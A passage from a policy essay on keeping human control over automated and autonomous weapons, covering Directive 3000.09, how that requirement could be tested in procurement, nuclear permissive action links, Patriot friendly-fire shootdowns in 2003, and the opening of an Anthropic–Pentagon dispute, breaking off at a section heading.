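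West Germany also weakens the explanation, because its toolmakers built heavy lathes too, and Boustan and colleagues think the German home market drove those designs. American firms might therefore have built large, expensive machines even without Air Force orders. The Air Force's influence on the early machines is well documented, but its responsibility for what American toolmakers failed to build twenty years later is only a plausible guess.

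### The parts of the design that lasted

Numerical control survived the decline of American toolmakers because the machines that replaced theirs also ran from coded instructions. Other parts of the 1950s design did not last.

| Part of the 1950s design | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Coded instructions | They ran 95 percent of Japan's lathe exports, by value, in 1985, but only about half of its boring, drilling and grinding machines |
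| A large computer to work out the cutter's path | Simple parts no longer needed one once the control had a microprocessor |
| APT and its specialist programmers | Programmers at Kongsberg still used APT for complex aircraft parts in the late 1970s |
| Sensors that check the tool's position | Japanese makers left them out, and microprocessors later made them cheap to add |
| Programming in an office | It varied with the plant, the firm and the union |

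The first row is the best evidence that the Air Force's choice had a lasting effect, but microprocessors are an obvious alternative explanation. They made coded instructions cheap, and would have done so even if the Air Force had not favoured that method. Without its money, numerical control might have arrived in the 1970s instead of the 1950s and looked much the same from then on.

Ordinary work stopped depending on large computers and APT specialists fairly quickly. Noble estimates that APT held back simpler languages for a decade. That roughly fits the dates, since the Japanese designs for a wide market appeared in the late 1960s, about ten years after work on APT began. But electronics also became much cheaper in those years, so the delay may have had little to do with APT.

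### Jobs after 1970

Boustan and colleagues measured what happened to employment as the machines spread. They could not simply compare firms that bought the machines with firms that did not, because growing or struggling firms might be more likely to buy. Instead, they estimated how exposed each industry was from the kinds of tool it had used in 1958:

exposure of an industry = the sum, over tool types, of (the type's share of the industry's tools in 1958) × (the computer-controlled share of that type's exports so far).

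The shares are by value, and the export figures come from Japan, Germany and Italy. Suppose an industry's tools in 1958 were 60 percent lathes and 40 percent grinding machines. If 80 percent of exported lathes and 30 percent of exported grinding machines are computer-controlled, the industry's exposure is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 percent. Aircraft makers had high exposure because they relied on boring and milling machines, which switched to computer control early. Car makers had lower exposure, partly because they relied on gear-cutting machines, which switched late.

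For each rise of 10 percentage points in exposure, output per worker rose by about 9 percent and the number of production workers fell by about 11 percent. Employment rose among college graduates and fell among people with a high school education or less. The job losses were among non-union workers. Unions may have slowed the purchase of machines or bargained for job guarantees, but the study does not establish which.

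The researchers also compared 722 local labour markets between 1970 and 2000. Places more exposed to the machines lost more jobs in metal manufacturing, and the machines account for around two-thirds of the average local decline in that sector's share of employment. But total manufacturing employment hardly changed with exposure, because other kinds of factories hired workers.

These results held up when the researchers controlled for import competition and earlier trends in local employment, though the comparison between industries covers only seven industry groups. The effect on total employment is less settled. An earlier version, *Automation After the Assembly Line*, reported a rise, while the 2024 revision found a small fall within industries, which could easily be due to chance. The peer-reviewed version, *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing* (2025),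 keeps the main findings on productivity and production workers.

None of this shows that the Air Force caused the job losses. The researchers excluded American toolmakers from the measure so that demand from American factories would not distort it, which meant they were tracking machines that foreign firms had developed mainly for domestic customers. Blaming the Air Force would also require an estimate of what would have happened without its money. If record-playback had been adopted instead, employers would probably still have cut jobs, since General Electric's engineers expected one machinist's tape to run many machines. A count of jobs also does not show who set the feeds and speeds in the jobs that remained.

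### How much of Noble's argument stands

Noble's account of why the early machines sold is his best-supported claim, and the locked controls at Lynn suggest he was also right about what many managers wanted.

The claim that technical merit cannot explain why numerical control won is reasonable for 1955 but not for 1980. By then small Japanese firms were buying it in large numbers without American subsidies, because it had become cheap and useful to them. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, reports that the historian Merritt Roe Smith had complained that Noble neglected economic explanations of innovation, and the Japanese purchases support that complaint.

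The labour historian David Brody, who agreed with Noble about the importance of workers' control, attacked his book partly for a gap between what the military wanted and what corporate managers wanted. That gap is probably the most serious problem with using this case to show that a dominant buyer decides what is left to people. Whether a machinist could edit a program depended much less on what the Air Force had asked for than on the employer, the size of the plant and the strength of the union. Noble similarly argues in his essay that workers and managers fight over a machine's use again after it reaches the shop floor, and that the result depends on which side is stronger.

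## Whether a buyer can write human control into a requirement and test for it

The Air Force may not have cared whether a machinist could edit a program, so machine tools can't show what happens when a buyer does care who decides and puts it in writing. The Pentagon has had a written policy on this for weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The directive's central rule on human control is a single sentence, which doesn't give a supplier enough detail to build a weapon or a tester enough to reject one.

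### What the directive requires

The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A commander might therefore exercise judgment only once, by deciding to switch a weapon on in a certain area for an hour.

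Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguity of the 2012 wording, and the Arms Control Association noted that the key phrase was still unexplained. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense were more favourable, and thought the new version, which grew from 15 pages to 24, made the approval process clearer without adding major limits on autonomous weapons.

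Some of the other rules are exact enough to test. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. A tester can set a boundary, move the target across it, and check whether the weapon does either. The controls must also make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's.

The directive is most precise about the difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not all aircraft of a particular model. The software may still find targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot. Under this definition, an operator who approves forty targets proposed by the software has apparently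 selected all forty, even if the operator gave each one little thought.

All these rules bind the Pentagon's own offices. A supplier has to follow only what a programme office writes into the contract, so somebody in that office must first decide what "appropriate" means for the weapon being bought.

### Which weapons senior officials review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

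Both versions of the ship's gun described earlier would probably avoid these reviews. With an approval button, the gun counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt. With only a halt switch, it counts as autonomous, but another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. If the navy mounted this second version on a vehicle and sent it to hunt enemy trucks, the gun would have to pass both reviews.

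The exemption from senior review makes sense because a missile leaves little time to respond and has nobody on board. But it also means senior officials don't have to examine some of the weapons whose operators have the least time to notice that what looks like a missile is an airliner. Exempt weapons must still be tested and meet the rule on human judgement. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for other weapons too.

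Past reviews could have given "appropriate" a practical meaning, as court rulings do for a vague law. But the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers have ever rejected a design because its operators had too little time or information.

### Testing without a pass mark

Every weapon the directive covers must undergo realistic testing, including a search for unanticipated behaviour. Testers must confirm that the algorithms in an AI system can be reprogrammed quickly with new data. After the first operational tests, any change to the software needs further testing to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features.

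Before a weapon that needs senior review is fielded, officials must also verify that its controls, training and tactics allowed appropriate levels of human judgement in trials. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, no number of trials and no maximum error rate. Its goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which somebody must also define as a number.

The Pentagon seems to have known this. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. For AI, the under secretary must work with the chief digital and AI officer on testable requirements that put the department's ethical principles into practice.

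### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The 2023 wording may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks.

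It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, an October article in the National Law Review, doesn't mention a new directive, but that is only weak evidence that none exists.

The June memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This describes a person on the loop, so the gun with only a halt switch would meet the definition.

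The Pentagon's targeting doctrine may be moving the same way. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, an April 2026 revision describes current practice as having a human in the loop and outlines later systems in which AI would start an action "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine guides commanders and sets no requirements for suppliers, but the Pentagon could move from approval to monitoring without changing the "appropriate levels" sentence.

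Congress has so far mainly asked to be informed. Section 1061 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 covers notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements. It also adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Neither change specifies a feature that a supplier must build.

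The bills for fiscal year 2027 go further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants the directive to cover mission planning, because lawmakers worry about AI that generates target lists. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has also approved rules, but Congress had not settled the final act by early October. The argument is partly about definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the current ones, while CSIS wants the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to cover the software that connects finding a target to attacking it.

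### Turning one sentence into tests

Suppose a navy wants more human control than the directive requires and writes into the contract for its gun, "A person must approve each engagement." This requirement does not specify what the operator sees, how long the operator has to respond, what happens if nobody answers, how the operator refuses, or what the system records. The numbers below are invented, but a real programme office would have to choose its own.

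Time is the hardest to arrange, because it depends on the radar and the missile as well as the screen:

time to decide = (detection range − last firing range) ÷ missile speed − processing time

If the radar detects a missile at 15 km and the gun must open fire before the missile comes within 3 km, the missile has 12 km to cover. At 300 metres per second, that takes 40 seconds. The computer needs 8 seconds to display the missile, which leaves the operator 32 seconds, enough to give 10 seconds each to three missiles that appear together. A missile flying at 900 metres per second leaves only about 5 seconds. To guarantee 10 seconds against that missile, the navy needs a radar that detects it at 19.2 km.

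A rule about human judgement has therefore become a rule about radar range. If the navy thinks of it after choosing the radar, it will have to buy another one, accept less time, or let the gun fire by itself. Assuming it finds the longer range, its full requirement might look like this:

| Left open by the sentence | Requirement | The gun fails if |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator sees | One screen shows speed, height, course, any civilian identification signal, and the reason for the "threat" label | trained crews approve firing at more than 1 percent of simulated airliners, or refuse more than 5 percent of missiles |
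| Time to decide | The operator has at least 10 seconds for each target, with up to three slower missiles at once | any target in the trials leaves less time |
| No answer | The gun holds fire and alerts a second operator | it fires, or the alert doesn't sound |
| Refusal | Refusing takes one press, like approving, and the gun asks again only if it has new information | refusal takes longer, or the same request returns |
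| Records | The log stores what the screen showed, who answered and when | an investigator can't reconstruct the decision |

The operator can use the full 10 seconds or press sooner. The trials need missiles as well as airliners because a crew that refused every request would never shoot down an airliner but would lose the ship to a missile.

Testing the 1 percent limit takes many trials. If crews wrongly approve a fraction *p* of airliners, the chance of *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 percent, that chance drops below 5 percent only at 299 trials. Crews with an error rate of nearly 14 percent would have a 5 percent chance of completing 20 trials without a mistake. Even 299 trials are weaker evidence if the same few crews repeat them and learn what to expect, or if everyone is more alert than they would be at four in the morning.

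### A gun that meets the sentence

Suppose the navy writes only the original sentence, and the supplier delivers a screen that shows the word "threat" and a four-second countdown. A sailor can approve with one press but must go through three menus to refuse. After a refusal, the radar registers the same object as a new track, which triggers another request. If a tired sailor has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving each request, ten requests raise the chance of at least one wrong approval to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

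The gun passes if the navy tests only whether a person presses a button to approve each engagement. A person does, and the press appears in the log, which records only button presses.

A short countdown and a quick approval both help a gun stop missiles, which is mainly what the navy is paying for, so the supplier could have designed for both without meaning any harm. The supplier could also interpret "engagement" as a whole raid, so that one press approves firing at every missile in it.

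The detailed version has gaps too. A supplier could fit everything on the required screen in type too small to read in time, and only the crew trials would reveal the problem. Requirements based on what crews do are harder to meet in name only than lists of display features.

### Who fills the gaps

Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that suppliers decide how people can control a system when public buyers leave this out of the contract. They warn that oversight can then be "technically present but practically unusable", for instance because the interface is poor or people have too little time. They want buyers to specify where a person must confirm a decision, how to override the system, who may do so and where unusual cases go, then test all this with representative users before accepting delivery. Their list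 also covers explanations, training, records, and approval of updates that change how the system behaves.

The last item matters for the gun. If the supplier changes the software that labels threats, a crew that has learned when to distrust the old labels may misjudge the new ones, even though the button still works. The directive requires tests after such changes, but a tester who checks only the safety features could miss the crew's misjudgments.

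Abbasi and colleagues built their list from earlier research on AI, requirements and public purchasing. The list is useful for finding omissions in a contract, but they haven't tried it on a real purchase, so it can't show how often suppliers exploit those omissions. In at least one case, SAGE, programmers had to agree among themselves what vague specifications meant.

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), Daniel Lugo and James Davis of Purdue University looked for gaps in the Pentagon's guidance. They invented a programme in which AI combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. They took it through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software, and did the same with an ordinary flight-planning program. The comparison helps separate problems specific to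 AI from those that affect any software.

At each step they checked whether the guidance specified what a programme office should produce or decide, and rated it Explicit, Partial or Absent. Partial means the guidance is relevant but not specific enough for different offices to apply it consistently. Their findings on human oversight fit that description. The rules are scattered across supplementary documents instead of appearing in the plans and reviews that every programme has to complete, so each office has to interpret them for itself.

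This shows where a conscientious programme office would have to improvise. It doesn't show that real offices do it badly, since the programme is imaginary, the ratings depend on the researchers' judgement, and the analysis stops before anyone builds or uses the system. Lugo and Davis also worked from a November 2025 list of documents. The main ones they list don't include Directive 3000.09, which would add rules if the system counted as part of a weapon.

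Even a well-written requirement has no effect on a purchase that bypasses the procurement process. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed city employees for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How US Cities Govern AI*, first released in 2024, and found that AI often reached cities without a conventional tender. Some purchases cost too little to require one, and some AI arrived as a new feature in software the city already used. *AI Procurement Checklists*, a 2024 study by Tom Zick and colleagues, drew on the experience of officials in Brazil, Singapore and Canada and found that checklists could fail for lack of expertise or because of problems with risk categories and transparency. Interviews like these can explain how a rule gets bypassed but not how often. Cities also have much less money and bargaining power than the Pentagon.

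None of this research measures whether better requirements lead to better control. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar purchases with and without detailed requirements by planting errors in the systems' recommendations and counting how many the operators caught.

### How exact the wording should be

The best argument for a vague rule is that one directive has to cover homing missiles, ships' guns and weapons nobody has designed yet. A supplier can easily provide 10 seconds against the slower missile in the example, but can't against the faster one with the same radar. A single minimum time for every weapon would either be too low to protect anyone or rule out defences that crews need. It could also go out of date, and a supplier who has to provide 10 seconds has little reason to provide 20.

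But unless someone defines "appropriate", a supplier can't design a weapon to meet the requirement, and a tester can't fail one for not meeting it. The Pentagon has been more specific about software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, under which a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions critical to security or safety. The instruction clearly identifies the decision a person must make, but a reviewer with a thousand changes to approve could still comply without reading them.

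The two positions can be reconciled by keeping the policy general and putting numbers in each contract. The directive is more or less written for this arrangement. It works only if programme offices write the numbers, and Lugo and Davis give some reason to doubt that these offices get enough help to do so. Publishing even a few anonymised review decisions would give them examples to copy, though the Pentagon might reasonably worry about revealing a weapon's limits to an enemy.

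Offices are also under pressure to move faster. A memo signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also tells approving officials to use test results from other services and agencies. Reusing results saves time, but it is riskier when judging whether operators can tell a hostile drone from a friendly one than when judging whether a gun can hit a drone, because operators' performance depends on their training and on what else is in the sky. The memo's principles partly allow for this by counting the delivery or testing of a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely.

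## Whether required human control survives in use, from nuclear locks and Patriot missiles

People can be in control of a weapon when it passes its acceptance tests and then lose that control in service, as crews, orders and enemies change. The Pentagon had this problem with both nuclear weapons and the Patriot air defence missile. Only governments buy these weapons, so commercial customers can't have caused the problem.

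### Why Kennedy wanted locks

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. When President Kennedy took office in 1961, the United States had assigned nuclear weapons to allied forces in Europe. According to a briefing by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Kennedy wondered whether American control of these weapons "actually conformed to law." Officials wanted locks in case an ally seized a weapon or a disturbed individual tried to fire one. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons until plans for the locks were under way.

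Congress had similar doubts. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, OpEdNews' reprint of the briefing, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied aircraft.

Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. It included American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters, and Wiesner expected it to cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. The narrowest option covered only Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft ready to take off at short notice. The order went further than some advice Kennedy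 had received. The Partridge report, also covered in the OpEdNews reprint, had found the safeguards on American-held weapons adequate and identified the seizure of allied-held weapons as the greater concern.

Wiesner listed four aims for a lock, in increasing order of difficulty: stopping a deranged individual, satisfying the legal requirement for American control, preventing soldiers from using a weapon without orders in a crisis, and making a stolen weapon useless. He thought the existing equipment would help a great deal against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops, but that no available lock could make a stolen weapon completely useless.

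The equipment also varied by weapon. Most aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles were to have coded locks, while some older bombs would get simpler combination locks until engineers had something better. The plan had nothing specific for the Davy Crockett, a weapon small enough for troops near the front line. In March 1963 a National Security Council memo, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), put the NATO locks among the government's most urgent work. But that August the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on the long-range missiles based in the United States until a feasibility study was ready.

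### Why some officers resisted

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying conflict the "always/never" dilemma. A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders its use, and never work otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it could also block a use the president has ordered if the only people who know the code are dead.

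Officers had reason to worry that a Soviet attack could leave a crew with a working missile and nobody to unlock it. Blair (2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, describes secret studies that concluded a few Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Presidents had therefore given some senior commanders authority to launch under certain conditions.

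Wiesner answered that people at any level of command could hold the numbers, including the American officer guarding the weapon. In an emergency, headquarters could release a number to the field, and the weapon would be as ready to use as it had been before the lock was installed. This made the locks easier for the services to accept, but it also meant that identical locks could give a president a great deal of control or very little, depending on who held the numbers.

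### Eight zeros

The best-known dispute about whether required human control survives in use concerns the Minuteman missile. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Bruce Blair (2004) claimed that Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range missiles and bombers, had set the missiles' unlocking code to eight zeros. Blair had served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, according to the National Park Service. He wrote that Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, was shocked to hear of it.

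The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Pentagon whether this was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. By then Blair had founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

Blair's claim about the zeros concerns the code that enabled a Minuteman missile, so that it would accept a launch command. The crew then had to turn keys to launch it, so people who call the zeros a launch code are confusing two steps. The enabling code also differed from the lock on a bomb in Europe, which kept the weapon itself from arming. Blair blurred this distinction when he subtitled his essay "The Case of the Missing 'Permissive Action Links'". Even if he was right about Minuteman, it doesn't follow that anybody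 had defeated the NATO locks.

In reply to the denial, Blair (2015) cited Air Force manuals. The 1973 manual has the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and its launch checklist has no step for entering another number. The March 1978 manual includes one. The denial could still be true in a narrow sense, because the 1973 manual also describes an enable switch that made a "secure code" available to another panel. The zeros may have been a setting that released this stored code, rather than the code itself. In either case, the crew already had what it needed to unlock the missile.

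Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, which Blair quotes, is stronger evidence on that point. It describes a plan to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre and sending it with the launch order. Blair calls this the first technical obstacle to an unauthorised launch and attributes the change to staffing. The command wanted fewer crews and was willing to let one officer sleep during a shift, so it needed a replacement for the rule that two people must always watch each other. By his account, a president's concern from the early 1960s led to an effective Minuteman lock only in 1977, when the lock also solved the command's staffing problem.

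### How Patriot's automatic mode became normal

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where a small crew watches the screens. It can run in semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only after an operator authorises it, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The first mode works like the ship's gun with the approval button and the second like the one with only a halt switch, except that Patriot's users can choose between them.

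Much of the inside history of Patriot comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few people would object to a computer running that battle, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes among many aircraft, where mistakes in identification are more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode.

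That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for crews to work through each step by hand. Crews used the automatic mode, and the Army was confident in it after the war. It then reduced the experience and training of its crews. Hawley had argued for caution in a 1992 paper. More than a decade later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq.

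Throughout, Hawley says, the Pentagon formally required air and missile defence systems to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station." The Army could therefore change how much its operators decided without violating the requirement.

### Two shootings in 2003

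On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

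The Tornado's electronic identification system had probably lost power without the crew knowing, so it did not respond to Patriot's query. A second set of identification codes might have helped, but the Patriot battery hadn't loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through another battery. US investigators concluded that the operators had followed their rules and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

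The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the event. Even a minute would not have helped a crew that followed its Army training, which the inquiry found taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

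After that, commanders wanted a second look at each target, so Patriot units left their launchers on standby. Even in automatic mode, nothing would fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile searched for a target and hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

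An Army board wanted to reprimand the director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. The standby rule had given the director a real veto, but making the launchers ready removed it, which the director apparently didn't realise.

### A veto without information

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's defence against Iraqi missiles a substantial success. Its task force credited the batteries with eight successful engagements of ballistic missiles and a ninth probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriots mistakenly shot two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights. Because there were so few real missiles, those two aircraft still made up 18 percent of the eleven engagements by US Patriots.

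Given those numbers, an operator's approval may also add very little. If the crew sees only a missile symbol and has no other information, all eleven requests to fire look the same, so it has to approve or refuse them all. Refusing would save two aircraft and let nine missiles through. A sensible crew would approve everything, and its veto would have no effect. To do better, it needs evidence the computer hasn't used, such as reports over a link to somebody who knows where the friendly aircraft are. Machinists had that kind of evidence because they could measure the part and watch the cut themselves.

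The task force found that Patriot crews had little of the information they needed to refuse to fire. The electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The Register (2004) printed a story in which a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and told the people inside not to shoot. It is only an anecdote, but in it the person who had the information to refuse lacked the authority to do so.

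Hawley found that the Army had known about some of these errors. Patriot had misclassified targets in a series of operational tests, but later software didn't fully fix the problem and operators' training didn't cover it. Developers assumed operators would catch the mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could. Testers officially treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of the system's performance. When soldiers performed poorly, testers often recorded a training problem to fix later, but usually nobody fixed it.

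Training emphasised drills over judgement, and the Army put inexperienced people in important crew positions. Its own investigators wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training. Hawley had an interest in this conclusion, since the Army had ignored his warnings, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system.

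Problems with human control are difficult to fix after a system is delivered. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service, and wants certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot's history partly supports this argument. Units introduced the standby rule within days, and the Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors still appeared in tests of new software.

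### What the locks had in their favour

If nobody acts, a locked nuclear bomb stays disarmed, but a Patriot in automatic mode fires. The lock also requires very little judgement in use, because an officer without the code can't arm the weapon, whether tired or alert. A Patriot operator has to judge an unfamiliar case correctly within seconds, perhaps after weeks in which the computer was always right.

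But this physical difference can't be the whole explanation. Minuteman missiles also had a lock, but their crews had what they needed to open it. Patriot launchers on standby had a barrier too, but one misunderstood order removed it. A barrier protects a decision only if the people it restrains can't remove it on their own or by accident.

The NATO locks also had a persistent political sponsor in President Kennedy. FAS's *NSAM List*, a catalogue of his national security memos, includes one from April 1961 on protecting weapons in Europe against unauthorised use. Kennedy (1963) was still asking for a summary of the lock procedures in November of that year. No president seems to have paid similar attention to Patriot's automatic mode. Its use spread through an operating choice that looked sensible after 1991 and required no new contract.

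The NATO locks had both a barrier and a sponsor, so it is hard to separate their effects. Minuteman suggests that a lock without sustained pressure can leave the operators in control for years. The declassified orders on the NATO locks show what Kennedy wanted, but not how units later handled the combinations. The lack of unauthorised use doesn't prove the locks worked, because there had been none before they were installed.

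After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force put Patriot under a restriction closer to a nuclear lock. Batteries were no longer allowed to fire, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved each engagement. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after the change.

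### The case for less human involvement

Patriot's automatic mode is easier to justify against faster threats. Hawley accepts that it is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together, and that operators who trust the computer too little can also get people killed. Suppose 20 missiles arrive within a minute, and one operator needs 10 seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve only six, so the other 14 get through even if Patriot never misses. A few extra seconds would have done much less harm in Iraq, where nine missiles arrived in 30 days.

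The ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles matters as much as speed. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles over the same 41,000 flights, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2 percent of its engagements would have hit friendly aircraft. That is a reasonable argument for automatic fire in a heavy attack, but it doesn't justify leaving the automatic mode on between attacks, when most of what the radar detects is friendly.

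Future battles may be more confusing as well as faster. The Defense Science Board task force expected Patriot crews to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time, and recommended more operator control for that reason. People could exercise some of that control before the fighting starts. The British inquiry wanted the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile to reflect the known threat from Iraq, and people can set those criteria when no missile is approaching.

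*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines Patriot and three airliners that air defence forces shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Such cases can show how human approval fails, but not how often operators correctly refused to fire, so accidents alone are not enough to determine how much human involvement is best.

Better evidence would come from trials in which ordinary crews face the same attacks in both modes. Some attacks should be heavy, and others should contain a single missile among many friendly aircraft, with false tracks and broken identification equipment introduced without warning. Testers would vary the time and information available, and count the missiles that got through and the friendly aircraft that crews fired on. If crews with a full minute and a good link to headquarters still approved nearly every false target, their approval would add little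 except delay. If they caught most of the errors, the Army would have a reason to pay for longer-range radar and better communications before giving up the approval step.

The Army ran a trial of new Patriot software in 2006, and Hawley reports that mistaken shootings were still "all-too-frequent." But the crews had not met their training goals beforehand, so the trial couldn't show how much of the problem came from the machine and how much from the crews' training.

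## Whether the Pentagon can set the limits on commercial AI models

Only governments buy Patriot batteries, so the manufacturer doesn't have to consider civilian customers. Anthropic sells its AI model Claude mainly to private customers, and its largest known Pentagon contract was worth a tiny fraction of its revenue. In 2026 the company refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon moved to bar it from defence contracts. The dispute tests how much a government can demand of a supplier that doesn't depend on its money.

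The disagreement is mostly over who sets the limits. The Pentagon already has a policy on human judgement in the use of weapons, but it can change that policy without anyone's permission. Anthropic wanted limits that the Pentagon couldn't change alone.

### From a contract to an ultimatum

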